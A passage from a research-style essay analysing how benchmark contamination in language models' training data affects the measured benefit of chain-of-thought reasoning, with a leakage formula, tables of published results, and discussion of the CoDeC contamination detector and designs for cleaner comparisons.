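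MiniSCAN is a poor comparison for SCAN because it has difficulties of its own. When answering directly, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored within about one point of each other on COGS, SALT and List Functions, but on MiniSCAN Gemini scored 47.3% and DeepSeek-V3 16.5%. Something specific to MiniSCAN, perhaps the way each model splits invented words into tokens, accounts for this 31-point difference. SALT is probably a fairer comparison, because its input is English and it is very unlikely to have leaked. Its direct average was 37.72%, which reduces SCAN's lead from 42 points to 25. Difficulty could still explain the remaining lead, because SALT's output consists of artificial words and its prompts have only four demonstrations.

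A better test would use the parts of SCAN's grammar that English doesn't explain. In SCAN, "jump around left" means to turn left and jump, four times in a row. A solver who has never seen the grammar could hardly guess that. Five to eight demonstrations probably don't cover every construction in the test commands. Correct answers to commands with a construction the demonstrations don't show would be strong evidence that the model saw SCAN in training. Zheng and colleagues' published averages don't report those commands separately.

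### Where CoT helped on SCAN

CoT raised the scores of four models on SCAN, more than on any other benchmark.

| Model | SCAN, direct (%) | SCAN, CoT (%) | CoT gain on SCAN | CoT gain on MiniSCAN | CoT gain on SALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 51.00 | 57.40 | +6.40 | −2.20 | −7.66 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32.60 | 38.60 | +6.00 | −6.49 | +5.34 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 37.60 | 41.00 | +3.40 | −4.70 | −6.17 |
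| Qwen2.5-72B | 88.05 | 88.55 | +0.50 | +2.00 | +4.17 |

The Qwen gain is about five commands in 1,000 and means little. The other three gains are larger, and all three of those models lost accuracy with CoT on MiniSCAN. This could be a sign of leakage, if writing about the grammar first helped the models recall it. Gemma 2 9B fits that explanation less well, because it gained almost as much on SALT, where there was probably nothing to recall. GPT-4o mini fits it best, because SCAN was the only one of the nine benchmarks on which CoT helped it.

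The English wording of SCAN's commands could explain the smaller models' gains without leakage. The models were worse at inferring rules than at applying them, and the wording makes the rules nearly explicit. That leaves mainly a long sequence of actions to carry out, which CoT usually helps with. This would not explain why DeepSeek-V3 lost 10 points on the same commands.

### The averages without SCAN

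The table recalculates the headline result from the benchmark averages to show how much it depends on the high SCAN scores, whatever their cause. The last column is direct answering's lead over CoT divided by the CoT score.

| Benchmarks included | Direct (%) | CoT (%) | Gap (points) | Lead relative to CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 30.15 | 25.02 | 5.13 | 20.5% |
| All but SCAN | 26.07 | 20.65 | 5.43 | 26.3% |
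| All but SCAN, ARC-AGI, COGS and List Functions | 26.85 | 20.80 | 6.05 | 29.1% |
| SALT only | 37.72 | 34.15 | 3.57 | 10.5% |

Removing SCAN widens the gap by only 0.3 points but raises the relative lead from 20.5% to 26.3%. Most of that rise comes from dividing by a smaller average. SCAN had by far the highest scores, so removing it lowers the CoT average by more than four points, and even the old gap divided by the new average would be 24.8%. The gap in points is therefore the better guide here.

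The third row removes every benchmark whose test items the models are likely to have seen. The gap grows again, but only because RAVEN, which has very large and somewhat suspicious losses, now has more weight. Removing RAVEN too leaves a gap of 5.10 points on the remaining four benchmarks, the same as the published average for all nine.

On SALT, which gives the cleanest single result, CoT lowered the scores of 13 of the 16 models, and the average score across all 16 fell by 3.57 points. Leaked test items therefore can't be the main reason for CoT's losses. But this calculation doesn't account for exposure to rules and formats, which affects more of the benchmarks and is harder to remove.

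### ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI puzzles in the 2025 comparison appear to be the public ones, which have been online with their solutions since 2019. Chollet published the training half so that solvers could learn the format and basic ideas such as objects and counting, so developers who train models on it are using it as intended. Official scores come from other puzzles, which the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, keeps unpublished. Researchers who use the public puzzles can't be sure that they are unfamiliar to a model.

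The best evidence that ARC-AGI material reached a model comes from the foundation's own checks of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, reported in *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). The prompt contained only grids of digits and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours, yet the model wrote in its reasoning, "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC-AGI assigns those colours to the digits 3 and 6, so the model must have recognised the format and remembered its colour code.

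Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC data are well represented in the model's training. The observation supports a slightly narrower conclusion, that the model had seen a good deal of writing about ARC-AGI, which isn't quite the same as having memorised the puzzles. The puzzle files contain digits and no colour names, so the model probably learned which colour each digit stands for from something else, such as papers, discussions or programs that draw the grids. Chollet and colleagues can't tell whether the exposure was deliberate or how much it helps.

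They also argue that keeping a benchmark's puzzles secret no longer fully protects it. If the hidden puzzles closely resemble the public ones, a model trained on a lot of public material can do well on the hidden ones without having learned to handle unfamiliar problems in general.

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) note in *PotARCin* that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 were reportedly trained on ARC-AGI training data, and they think other leading models probably were too. Neither o3 nor Opus 4.6 was among the 16 models.

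A model could also learn a puzzle's rule from public material other than the puzzle itself. Beger and colleagues drew on two collections of programs that generate new examples of each training puzzle, and on programs that solve the puzzles, some from a competition to write the shortest ones. From these sources they found a working solver for 394 of the 400 training puzzles. Moghe and Chin mention a published set of plain-language descriptions of the puzzles.

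Beger and colleagues also wrote 50 new puzzles and tested five leading models on them. For each puzzle, a model had to use the rule in five ways, including writing it as a program, spotting examples that break it and working backwards from an output to an input. The models passed all five tests for 21–58% of the public training puzzles, but only 1–8% of the new ones. The new puzzles are probably harder, since the researchers place them between ARC-AGI and its more difficult successor, so exposure alone may not explain the drop. Still, the drop shows that results on the public set can be a poor predictor of results on new puzzles.

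The files were very likely in some of the training data, but they did little to improve the direct answers, and their presence does not mean that the 16 older models had memorised the solutions. The highest direct score on ARC-AGI was Gemini 1.5 Pro's 17.25%, and a model that could recite the public solutions would have scored far higher.

MiniARC and 1D-ARC share part of this problem. They have their own puzzles, but both use ARC-AGI's format of grids of digits, and a model trained on ARC-AGI would already have seen rules like 1D-ARC's for moving and recolouring blocks. It is unknown whether any model was trained on either benchmark's test items.

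### BIG-bench and its marker string

Benchmark items could also reach a model through BIG-bench, a large public collection of test tasks for language models built by many contributors. To help prevent this, its creators put a unique random string, called a canary string, into the task files so that developers could filter any document containing it out of their training data.

The filter did not always work. *To the Cutoff... and Beyond* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) cites OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 as evidence that BIG-bench examples had leaked into that model's training data. *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (jmason.ie, 2024) quotes a test of 19 BIG-bench tasks on GPT-4-base, the version of GPT-4 before its later rounds of training. For several of them, the model reproduced large parts of the code exactly. One of those tasks was ARC-AGI, under its old name. That is good evidence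 that the BIG-bench copy of ARC-AGI was in GPT-4's training data, although reproducing a task's code doesn't prove that the model had memorized the puzzles.

Several models can write out the marker string. The blog lists GPT-4-base and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* adds the newer Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Llama-3.1-405B also produced the string in an informal test. This result is one of the few direct observations about any of the 16 models that Zheng and colleagues compared.

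A model that can recite the BIG-bench string may not have seen any BIG-bench tasks, because the string also appears in blog posts about testing AI and in markers that other benchmarks made by extending it. Reciting it does show that the developer didn't remove every document containing it. Google, for example, has confirmed that it doesn't filter by these strings and uses other methods to keep benchmarks out of its training data. Those methods may work well, so Gemini could know the string without knowing the tasks.

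This matters for List Functions because BIG-bench probably contains a version of it. If so, its lists and answers have been in the same public collection as the ARC-AGI task that GPT-4-base recited. The functions date back to Joshua Rule's 2020 doctoral thesis, but the exact prompts in the 2025 comparison are newer. Zheng and colleagues took them from a version that some of them had prepared for another 2025 paper. Models are more likely to have seen the rules than the specific items, since most of the rules are common in code.

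### COGS, MiniSCAN and RAVEN

*COGS* (2020), by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, introduced a benchmark that tests whether a network can interpret a familiar word in a structure where it has never seen that word. For example, a network might see hedgehogs in training only in sentences where they do something, then have to interpret a sentence in which something happens to a hedgehog. This is a valid test for a network trained only on the COGS sentences, but a language model has already read about hedgehogs in both roles, so the combination isn't new to it.

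Zheng and colleagues weakened the design further by taking the ten demonstrations from the test data, which removes the gap Kim and Linzen built between training and test sentences. A language model then only has to learn the notation COGS uses for events, agents and objects. That notation has been public since 2020, along with many solved examples, some of which Sun and colleagues, among others, have printed. Even so, the average direct score was only 19.73%. The models have probably seen COGS, but evidently not often enough to write its formulas reliably.

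On MiniSCAN, the invented words stand for only three operations (repeating, swapping and placing one part between two copies of another). A model that knew this list in advance would only have to match three words to three operations, which can be done in six ways. The benchmark dates from 2020, so a model could have learned the list from a paper. But the low scores, including 1.1% for Llama-3.1-8B with direct answering, suggest that few models used such knowledge, if they had it.

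It is unknown whether RAVEN was in the training data. The original consists of pictures, which would have taught a text model little, and the text version dates from 2023. Models averaged only 17.25% on RAVEN with direct answering, so they are unlikely to have memorised the whole benchmark, though they may have seen its rules. The same is true of COGS and ARC-AGI, where direct scores were also low.

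These verdicts apply to models from 2025 and earlier. Zheng and colleagues' paper links to a public repository with their code and data, so all nine benchmarks have since been available in one place. A model trained on a later web crawl could have seen even the SALT items, so repeating the comparison on current models would carry a higher risk of contamination than the original did.

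## How leaked data changes the measured benefit of reasoning

Training on a benchmark usually raises a model's score on it, but the effect on the CoT gain is harder to predict. The gain is the score with CoT minus the score with direct answering, and a leak can raise one more than the other. If a model has memorised the answers, it can give them without reasoning, so the leak mainly helps direct answering. Leaked step-by-step solutions mainly help CoT, because the model may be able to use them only by writing them out.

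### Averaging clean and leaked items

Suppose that a share c of a benchmark's items leaked into a model's training data. Let G be the CoT gain on the clean items, and let m_CoT and m_direct be the model's accuracy on the leaked items with and without reasoning. An evaluator who doesn't know which items leaked measures the average over both groups:

measured gain = (1 − c) · G + c · (m_CoT − m_direct).

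The table applies this formula to made-up numbers for a benchmark with 30% leaked items. On the clean items, the model scores 20% with direct answering and 25% with CoT, so the true gain is 5 points.

| What leaked | Leaked items, direct (%) | Leaked items, CoT (%) | Whole benchmark, direct (%) | Whole benchmark, CoT (%) | Measured gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 20.0 | 25.0 | 5.0 |
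| Answers | 95 | 85 | 42.5 | 43.0 | 0.5 |
| Worked solutions | 40 | 95 | 26.0 | 46.0 | 20.0 |
| Enough to answer easily either way | 99 | 99 | 43.7 | 47.2 | 3.5 |

Suppose 30% of the test items have leaked and reasoning's true gain, measured on the other 70%, is 5 points. If the answers leaked and the model scores 85% on those items with reasoning and 95% without it, the measured gain is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × (85 − 95) = 0.5 points, so reasoning looks almost useless. If the solutions leaked and the scores are 95% with reasoning and 40% without it, the measured gain is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × (95 − 40) = 20 points, four times the true gain. If both methods score near 100% on the leaked items, the measured gain is about 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 points.

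All three leaks raise the overall CoT score to between 43% and 47%, so you can't tell from that score which kind of leak occurred. The error in the measured gain is c · (m_CoT − m_direct − G), which is the fraction of items leaked times the difference between the gain on leaked items and the gain on clean ones. If the two gains are equal, the error is zero however many items leaked.

A leak can also reverse the sign of the measured benefit. If CoT actually lowers a model's score by 5 points, leaked solutions to about 8% of the items would hide the whole loss. Leaked answers have a smaller effect per item, and would cancel a true gain of 5 points only if a third of the items had leaked.

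According to the formula, leaked answers are an unlikely cause of the losses in the nine-benchmark comparison. At the table's accuracies, a model with no true gain or loss would show the average 5.1-point loss only if half the items had leaked. It would then score at least 48% with direct answering, but the 16 models averaged 30%. If a fifth of the items had leaked, the loss on the clean ones would still be 3.9 points, close to the 3.6-point loss on SALT, which was very unlikely to have leaked. If solutions had leaked, the true loss would be larger than the measured one.

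The later gain on ARC-AGI is harder to defend. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 14.5 points from CoT on puzzles that had been public for years. A model with no true gain would show the same result if 26% of the puzzles had leaked and it had the table's accuracies for leaked solutions. The leaked puzzles would account for about 25 of the 30 points in its CoT score. That seems extreme, but we can't rule it out from the two published scores alone.

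### Memorised answers

*The Illusion of Reasoning* (Lan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that memorised answers shrink the CoT gain. The paper studies two maths models with 7 billion weights, Qwen2.5-Math and DeepSeek-Math. The developers of both models have said that they trained them on the training questions of GSM8K and MATH, so those questions can stand in for leaked test items.

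For comparison, a language model wrote a new version of each question with a different story and different numbers but the same steps. In one original, a stack of 6 books is 12 inches thick and each inch holds 80 pages, so the average book has 160 pages. In the new version, a stack of 5 notebooks is 15 inches thick and each inch holds 90 pages, so the average notebook has 270 pages. People checked 200 of the new versions, found 198 correct and judged 187 to be as hard as the originals.

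When Qwen2.5-Math reasoned in full, it solved 95.8% of the GSM8K questions it had trained on and 96.2% of the new versions, so its scores showed no sign of memorisation. Lan and colleagues then made the models answer immediately by writing the start of each reply for them, up to the point where the answer belongs. They then did better on the questions from their training data than on the new versions.

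| Model | Benchmark | Questions from training (%) | Same questions, reworded (%) | Versions with new numbers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math | MATH | 49.3 | 43.1 | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek-Math | MATH | 37.3 | 30.0 | 20.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math | GSM8K | 29.7 | 27.3 | 21.7 |

The control was GSM1K, a set of similar questions newer than both models' training data. Neither model did clearly better on the original GSM1K questions than on versions with new numbers. Qwen2.5-Math scored 23.3% on the originals and 22.2% on the new versions, and DeepSeek-Math scored 16.0% and 18.3%.

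Memorisation can hide part of the gain from CoT. On reworded GSM8K questions from its training data, Qwen2.5-Math scored 94.6% with reasoning and 42.3% without, a gain of 52.3 points. On versions of those questions with new numbers, it scored 96.2% and 33.2%, a gain of 63.0 points. If 30% of a benchmark had leaked in this way, the measured gain would be about 3 points too low.

That is milder than in the imaginary benchmark, where the model recalled 95% of the leaked answers. Even the better model could give only half of the MATH answers it had trained on. CoT remained far better than direct answering on the memorised GSM8K questions, so there was no sign that reasoning led the model away from memorised answers. But a 3-point error matters more on pattern-based tasks, where the effect of CoT is often about 5 points, than on school maths, where it is about 60.

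Lan and colleagues also tested commercial models on the public test questions. They couldn't write the opening of these models' replies, so they just asked for the answer. GPT-4o, one of the 16 models in the nine-benchmark comparison, correctly answered 38.0% of 500 MATH problems and 32.9% of the versions with new numbers. If it did equally well on both sets when reasoning, memorisation would have lowered its measured CoT gain on the original problems by about 5 points. GPT-5.1 scored 39.6% and 37.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

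A model that answers correctly without written reasoning may have worked out the answer internally rather than recalled it, as *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) points out. The paper tests for memorisation by editing the question. A model that relies on memory should keep giving the old answer when an edit changes the meaning, and may fail when an edit changes only the wording. The table above supports the first prediction more than the second. On MATH, Qwen2.5-Math kept about two-thirds of its advantage when the questions were reworded, so a test that only rewords questions would miss much of the memorisation.

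Memorised items can also distort comparisons between two ways of reasoning. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) audits its benchmarks for this reason, arguing that when a model retrieves a memorised pattern, its results reveal little about the reasoning method under test.

### Worked solutions

The evidence that leaked solutions inflate the gain from chain-of-thought reasoning is less direct, because it mostly consists of scores with reasoning, without the matching scores for direct answers.

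Some researchers had reported that reinforcement learning improved models' mathematical reasoning even when the rewards were random or wrong. A random reward carries no information about which reasoning is correct, so any lasting improvement must draw on something the model already had. According to *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), these improvements appeared mainly in Qwen2.5 models on well-known competition benchmarks and seldom in models such as Llama. On a new dataset free of leaks, only accurate rewards produced steady improvement. The training had probably helped Qwen2.5 recall memorised material, which looked like better reasoning on the contaminated benchmarks.

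In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), deliberately adding the items from six benchmarks to a model's training data also raised its average accuracy on them from 42.5% to 53.3%.

Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, tested commercial models for contamination with SARA, a public set of tax-law cases. For each case, the model reads the relevant statutes and either computes the tax owed or decides whether a claim about the case is true. To estimate contamination, they showed each model the original text of a case among three slightly reworded copies and asked which came from SARA, then corrected for guessing and for the model's preference for certain positions in the list.

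The researchers call their main test "Direct QA", where "direct" means that the model works without a logic solver. The prompt still asks for a "reasoning" field before the final answer, so the scores count as CoT scores here. The table shows six of the models. The last two columns cover claims that require calculation, first in the original cases and then after the researchers changed the numbers in both the cases and the statutes.

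| Model | Estimated contamination (%) | All claims (%) | Claims with calculation, original (%) | Claims with calculation, new numbers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.5–92.0 | 94.9 | 99 | 75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.1–73.0 | 89.7 | 96 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7–61.0 | 93.0 | 98 | 82 |
| GPT-5.1 | 46.9–57.0 | 93.8 | 97 | 73 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.8–37.0 | 85.7 | 80 | 84 |
| GPT-4o | 24.5–29.0 | 83.5 | 80 | 80 |

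Models that recognised more of the cases tended to score higher. Across the nine models with both figures, the correlation between the lower contamination estimate and accuracy is 0.70 for claims and 0.76 for computing the tax. But newer models have more recent training data and are also more capable, so contamination and accuracy would correlate even if the leak had no effect on scores. Kordjamshidi and colleagues also say that the correlation doesn't establish a cause.

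The altered cases are better evidence. The four models with the highest estimates in the table lost 16 to 26 points on them, and the two with the lowest lost nothing. Among those four, though, the drop doesn't grow with the estimate, since GPT-5.1 lost as much as Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4.1 also lost 10 points when it had to compute the tax itself, despite its low estimate. The altered claims may have been harder, because the false ones differed from the correct tax by only 1–5%. A small arithmetic error could therefore lead to the wrong verdict.

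The results are therefore consistent with leaked cases raising accuracy when the models used reasoning, perhaps substantially. We can't tell from them whether the leak inflated the gain from CoT, because nobody measured the same models' accuracy on these cases without reasoning.

### Near the ceiling

If a model answers almost every item correctly without reasoning, CoT has little room to help, so the measured gain would be near zero whether the benchmark was fully leaked or just easy. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, CoT added little for the three models in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, which already scored 82–95% without it. The paper lists contamination as one possible cause. In 2018, when the questions were new, no system that their creators tested clearly beat random guessing, which scores about 25%. The rise in scores since then doesn't prove a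 leak, because later models are much more capable. But the small gain from CoT is not evidence that reasoning is useless for new science questions.

SCAN shows the same problem in a weaker form, because several models already got about 90% of its commands right by answering directly.

### Reasoning inside the direct answers

The measured gain also depends on how the evaluator obtains the direct answers. Ariel and colleagues found that when models were asked for only the answer to competition problems but responded at length, mostly with CoT, they were right 38.0% of the time. On the same problems, they scored 17.7% when forced to answer at once and 46.9% with CoT.

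This can disguise a leak. If 79% of the requested answers ran long, as Qwen4-Max's did, the 20-point gain in the imaginary benchmark with leaked solutions would shrink to 4.2 points by the rough formula for long answers. An evaluator might mistake 4.2 points for a plausible clean result, although the true gain of 5 points would also have shrunk, to about 1.

Forced answers vary less with the wording of the request. Across six wordings, average forced accuracy on school maths stayed between 22.8% and 25.1%, while the share of long answers ranged from a third to all.

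### Exposure to the task

Even if a model hasn't seen the test items, it may have seen other examples of the same task. Li and Flanigan found signs of such exposure in models from 2020 to 2023, which did better on datasets that existed when developers collected the models' training data than on later ones.

On the later datasets, the models rarely did statistically significantly better than always choosing the most common label, with or without demonstrations in the prompt. Much of what looked like learning from a few examples may therefore have been familiarity with the task.

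Later datasets may be harder, so Li and Flanigan removed tasks known to be difficult for language models, such as GSM8K. They also trained ordinary models on each dataset and found no relation between the models' accuracy and the year the dataset was released. For the newer models, the comparison still includes few later datasets, four for GPT-3.5-turbo and three for Meta's first LLaMA.

The finding is now mainly of historical interest as a claim about what models can do, because later models can learn new rules from examples, as Qwen2.5-72B did in the arithmetic puzzles with letters as operators. But Li and Flanigan's warning about old datasets still applies, because those datasets have had more time to enter the training data of later models.

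### Why a familiar task no longer tests learning

The list puzzle's demonstrations fit "after the first single-digit number" as well as they fit the intended rule. A model that had seen the List Functions rules in training would have a good reason to choose the intended rule even though the demonstrations don't favor it, and the evaluator would still count the answer as learning from examples.

Nwadike and colleagues point out that some benchmark questions test recall even when they haven't leaked into the training data. One example asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Someone who has never seen the name "appeal to ignorance" can't work it out by reasoning.

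Research on worked demonstrations suggests that this has happened to school and competition mathematics. Cheng and colleagues found that such demonstrations no longer made strong models more accurate than a plain request to reason did. When they replaced half of the text in the demonstrations with "XXX", accuracy hardly changed in most settings, and Qwen2.5-72B sometimes did slightly better. Better demonstrations, written by DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen2.5-Max, led to higher accuracy than the traditional ones, but rarely higher than using no demonstrations.

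Cheng and colleagues suggest that strong models learned so much similar reasoning in training that they no longer need examples of it in the prompt. Older and smaller models such as LLaMA2-7B and Llama-3.2-1B still benefited from such examples, which fits this explanation. The researchers didn't examine the training data, so it remains a hypothesis. Either way, a strong model's accuracy on these benchmarks is weak evidence of what it learned from the prompt.

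*Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a more direct test by using wrong demonstrations. It either swaps the arithmetic operators in the worked steps or replaces the final answers, and varies how many such examples the prompt contains. With four or five, accuracy was about the same as with correct examples, so the models were relying on prior knowledge. With 40, accuracy on GSM8K and on date questions fell by about half.

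The fall doesn't show that the models had learned the false arithmetic, because a confused model would also make more mistakes. A yes-or-no task about coin flips gives clearer evidence. A model with 8 billion weights began to reverse its answers when the answers in the examples were reversed. Examples can therefore override prior knowledge, but it may take dozens of them. Most of the nine benchmarks give the model between 2 and 10, so on a familiar task its prior knowledge would probably determine its answer.

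Demonstrations had more influence on tasks the models had trained on less. Yang and colleagues replaced short worked examples with long ones written by reasoning models. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy at joining the last letters of four words rose from 41.7% to between 76.0% and 88.3%, depending on which model had written the examples. On GSM8K, accuracy was 77.0% with the short examples and ranged from 62.0% to 82.5% with the long ones.

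Task exposure can also make it impossible to recover G from the measured gain. Leaked test items affect only a share c of a benchmark, so an evaluator who identified them could leave them out and recover G from the rest. Exposure to the rules affects every item that uses them. If all the rules are familiar, c is 1 and the measured gain no longer depends on G, so deleting items or writing new inputs for the same rules can't recover G.

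## Detecting leakage and building a clean comparison

An evaluator who suspects leakage can examine the model for signs of it or build a test that leakage affects less. Examining the model takes less work because it needs no new test items, but it often leaves unclear whether leakage occurred.

### Measuring memorisation with CoDeC

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) proposes CoDeC, short for Contamination Detection via Context. The evaluator only reads the probabilities that the model gives to existing text, so the model doesn't have to answer anything.

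1. Take an item x from the dataset and compute the average log-probability that the model gives to its tokens.
2. Put another item, chosen at random from the same dataset, in front of x and compute the same average for the tokens of x.
3. Subtract the first average from the second to get Δ(x), which is negative if the context lowered the model's confidence.
4. Repeat this for every item. The score is the share of items with Δ(x) < 0.

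If context lowers confidence on 300 of 1,000 items, the score is 30%. The researchers exclude the first ten tokens of x, where the model is still adjusting to the change of text, and average Δ over five randomly chosen contexts.

One example uses Pythia 1.4B, an open model that was not trained on GSM8K. The model read a GSM8K question about the number of students in a class, both alone and after an unrelated question about ticket prices. The ticket question indicated what kind of text would follow, and most tokens of the class question became more probable. The opposite happened with physics abstracts from the model's training data. After an abstract about a trapped ion, nearly every token of an abstract about trapping cold atoms became less probable.

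Memorisation could cause this in two ways. A model that already knows a dataset's style and vocabulary learns little from another sample in its context. The extra text may also disturb a memorised sequence, because the words no longer appear in the setting where the model learned them. When the researchers trained a small model on GSM8K, its attention narrowed to a few tokens and it almost stopped using the context. That fits the explanation, though they illustrate it with one model and three problems.

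CoDeC needs the probability of each token in a text, which anyone can compute for a model with public weights. It doesn't need the training data, and about 100 items give a stable score. Ten of the 16 models in the nine-benchmark comparison have public weights, so researchers could run CoDeC on them. Zawalski and colleagues scored more than 40 models, but not on any of the nine benchmarks.

### How well the score separates seen from unseen data

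The main test used 13 models whose training data is public. In 99.9% of random pairings, CoDeC gave a higher score to the dataset that a model had trained on than to the one published later, compared with 89.6% for the best of three older methods. Nearly all seen datasets scored above 80% and nearly all unseen ones below 60%, so the researchers treat scores above 80% as a warning and scores between 60% and 80% as ambiguous.

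This result is probably slightly inflated. The seen datasets were large collections such as Wikipedia and GitHub, while many of the unseen ones were benchmarks, so the groups differed in the kind of text as well as in exposure. A second experiment partly addresses this problem. The researchers trained four models further on ten datasets, some of them new to the models, and the scores rose above 90% every time.

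GSM8K provides a check within a single benchmark. Qwen2.5's developers say they deliberately trained on GSM8K's training questions and left out those that overlapped heavily with its test questions.

| Model | CoDeC score, training questions (%) | CoDeC score, test questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 45 | 11 |

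CoDeC detected the difference at every model size. But the 72B model scored only 45% on the questions used in training, a score normally treated as no evidence of contamination. Zawalski and colleagues think that large models rely less on memorised text. That may be right, but a low score for a large model then doesn't show that the data was absent from its training.

The low scores on the test questions don't rule out task exposure either, because all these models had been trained on thousands of similar questions. But exposure can sometimes raise the score. When the researchers trained Pythia on some questions from MMLU, a broad academic exam, its CoDeC score also rose steeply on MMLU questions it had never seen. A high score can therefore come from leaked questions or from similar material, and CoDeC can't distinguish the two.

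It may help to distinguish leaked questions from leaked solutions. On 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 70% on the problem statements and 14% on the worked solutions. If those scores are reliable, the model memorized the questions much better than the solutions, so leaked solutions are less likely to have inflated its chain-of-thought gain on these problems.

### What can mislead CoDeC

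The score depends on how much one item helps a model predict another, and this varies between datasets for reasons unrelated to training. If every item starts with a label such as "Question:", the model learns the label from the context and becomes more confident, which lowers the score even for data it has memorised. A dataset made of one repeated text scores 0% whether or not the model was trained on it. Mixing unrelated material raises the score. A mixture of maths questions, computer logs, a meeting transcript and writing instructions scored around 50%, though each part alone scored below 20%.

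Small datasets make the scores noisy. Llama-3.1-8B scored 62% on the problems of a 2025 mathematics competition held after its release, but there were only 30 problems, so the margin of error is about 17 points either way. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored over 99% on everything, apparently because its training for conversation made it bad at continuing ordinary text.

Pattern-based benchmarks are probably a bad fit for this method of detecting leakage. SCAN commands use a handful of words and COGS formulas all follow the same conventions, so seeing one item helps a great deal with the next. Both benchmarks might therefore score low even for a model that had memorised them.

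### An audit before a comparison of reasoning methods

In October 2026, *Structural Chain-of-Thought* ran CoDeC on its benchmarks before comparing ordinary written reasoning with reasoning written as a graph that a computer executes. It used Pythia-1.4B as a reference because that model's training data predates MATH and GSM8K. The table shows the scores in percent.

| Benchmark | Pythia-1.4B (reference) | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B | Falcon3-3B |
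|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 14.9 | 26.3 | 45.9 | 51.2 | 70.8 |
| GSM8K | 1.3 | 21.2 | 28.2 | 34.9 | 78.1 |
| GSM8K+ (arithmetic symbols redefined) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| iGSM (program-generated maths problems) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Entailment (science proofs) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| ProofWriter (logic proofs) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 31.1 |

The researchers conclude that parts of MATH and GSM8K were in the training data of all four newer models. The comparison with Pythia supports this, but no score reaches 80%, and only Falcon3's two scores reach the ambiguous range. The audited GSM8K problems came from a pool of about 7,000, while the official test set has only about 1,300, so most of the audited problems were probably public training questions, which many developers use on purpose.

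GSM8K+ keeps the wording of the problems but gives +, −, × and ÷ new meanings, which the prompt states. Its score of 0.0% doesn't show that memorisation is the only explanation for the GSM8K scores, although Zawalski and colleagues argue that it does. Every GSM8K+ prompt contains a set of definitions in the same layout, so a model learns from one item how to predict the definitions in the next. By their own account, shared formatting like this lowers the score even for training data.

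The same paper has a second piece of evidence for memorisation on GSM8K+. After training, Qwen3-4B built a correct graph for 44.3% of the problems, but the answer it then wrote was right only 0.2% of the time. In 42.0% of cases it wrote the answer to the original GSM8K problem. The researchers interpret this as recall, but a model that understood the problem and then used ordinary arithmetic would give the same answers. The close match between 44.3% and 42.0% fits the second explanation better, and the models that O'Brien and colleagues tested also fell back on ordinary arithmetic when the symbols changed meaning.

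The audit can't show whether leakage increased or reduced the benefit of reasoning. Averaged over the four newer models, versions trained to write reasoning beat versions trained to give only the answer by 14 points on MATH, 24 on GSM8K+ and 5 on iGSM. MATH has the highest CoDeC scores, but its gain falls between the other two.

### Detectors and models trained to reason

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (October 2025) gives the main reason to be careful with any leakage detector. It compares copies of Qwen2.5-7B trained on different data, using average accuracy on six benchmarks. A copy trained on 15,000 clean reasoning examples scored 42.47%, and one trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of the benchmarks scored 53.27%. A third copy, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, scored 61.18%. A high score on these benchmarks is therefore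 not evidence of leakage by itself, because enough clean training can raise accuracy even further.

In a separate experiment, the researchers leaked half of each benchmark and tested whether ten detectors could tell that half from the rest. The best detector scored 89.1%, where guessing would score 50%. After brief further reinforcement learning on clean problems, its score fell to 80.1%. The score of a simpler detector that uses only the model's confidence in its reply fell from 75.5% to 61.3%. Even so, the model remained about 7 points more accurate than one without the leak.

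CoDeC wasn't among the ten detectors, and nobody seems to have tested it in this setting. One result suggests that it might perform poorly. Most of the detectors analyze the model's reply, and when the researchers applied them to the question instead, accuracy was between 41% and 59% even before the further training. CoDeC also analyzes the text of the items. But it measures the effect of context rather than confidence alone, and it classifies whole datasets, which is easier than classifying single questions.

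If a detector finds no leakage in a reasoning model, that is therefore only weak evidence that there was none. Because the CoT gains of these models are now of most interest, comparisons have to rely more on tests designed to avoid leakage.

### Tests that leakage affects less

| Design | Effect on item leakage | Effect on task exposure |
|---|---|---|
| New items for the same rules | Stops it | None |
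| New rules or invented words for each test | Stops it | Stops exposure to the rules, but not to the kinds of steps |
| Private items | Stops it until the items get out | None if public items are similar |
| Items written after the training cutoff | Stops it for models trained earlier | None if earlier items are similar |

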